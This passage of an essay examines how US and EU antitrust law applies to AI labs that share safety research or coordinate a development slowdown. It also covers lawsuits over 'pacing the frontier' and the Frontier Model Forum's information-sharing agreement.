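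A letter wouldn't remove all the risk, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. According to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*, the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia oppose exceptions for particular industries and want close scrutiny of information sharing. Mondaq's *Collective Action Or Collusion* reports that in February 2026 ten attorneys general warned roughly 80 companies that joining voluntary programmes such as the US Plastics Pact could expose them to liability. It says such programmes are safer when each company decides for itself whether and how to meet the shared goals.

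EU law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition but allows some whose benefits reach consumers. A 2023 regulation exempts research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25 percent. Its conditions include full access to the final results for all parties, and it generally excludes agreements to limit output. The largest labs may together exceed 25 percent. Their project would not automatically be illegal, but they would have to justify it on its own merits.

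The confidentiality terms above fit these rules well, because labs that send their scores and schedules only to the coordinator exchange less sensitive information. The agreement should also leave each lab free to decide whether and when to use the documents. It should admit any other developer who can run the protocol. Publishing the results promptly helps, because a long period of exclusive access could put non-participants at a disadvantage.

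### Sharing results and agreeing to slow down

Suppose three labs discover that a new filter fails in large models. Each may decide to postpone its next training run, and these decisions are independent even if all three labs read the same report. But if they promise one another to wait until the filter is fixed, they have made an agreement about the pace of development. Mondaq places discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation much closer to the legal limit than sharing model vulnerabilities or defensive techniques. Lawfare, a legal publication, calls a coordinated pause possibly the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

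The main calls for coordination in 2026 asked for government backing, and some asked for legal protection. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to support an international system for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a September essay quoted by Holland & Knight, Amodei wrote that some useful coordination would need government support, including "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, interprets this as a request for a waiver that would let labs discuss joint limits on pace.

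Reports differ on how broad an antitrust exemption the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's proposal as a narrow waiver for safety measures, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The headline refers to Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

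AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies' public statements about pacing the frontier amounted to an illegal agreement, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. In his second essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would include limits on pace. Under such a law, companies could slow down without needing an agreement with each other.

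A joint pretraining experiment needs much less protection from competition law than a joint slowdown in AI development, and its organisers have good reason to keep the two separate. Lawfare has proposed that the agencies confirm they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason, which would probably be enough for the protocol described earlier. If the same meetings also covered how fast to build the next model, the experiment could become evidence in a case about coordinating the pace of development.

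### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The labs already have one formal channel for sharing safety information. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes the agreement's scope. Members may share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it for nine purposes, all related to safety or security.

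That description mentions training data only in connection with data poisoning and synthetic data. It lists poisoning both as an example of a vulnerability and as an attack that members may use shared information to defend against. Members may also use the information to generate synthetic fine-tuning data to correct known safety problems. A lab that found poisoned documents in a web crawl could clearly tell the others. A lab whose filter had failed to remove dangerous virology might be able to report it as a capability of concern. But a finding that aligned documents made no difference doesn't fit easily into any of the three categories, and the description includes no request for members to share their data mixtures. The full agreement isn't public, so it may allow more than this.

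The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols through a system designed to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports a more commercial use of the Forum, in which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI share information about rivals who train cheaper models on the three companies' outputs. Like data poisoning, this is an outside threat, which makes cooperation easier.

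For a joint pretraining experiment, members could add a fourth category to the agreement for the results of changes to training data, including null results. The Forum already has the legal and technical systems for confidential exchange, so this could be quicker than negotiating a new agreement. The Forum also plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, which would help because several developers are not members. However, members would need to think about the limits on use because knowledge of how documents shape a model's character, unlike a warning about a jailbreak, also has commercial uses.
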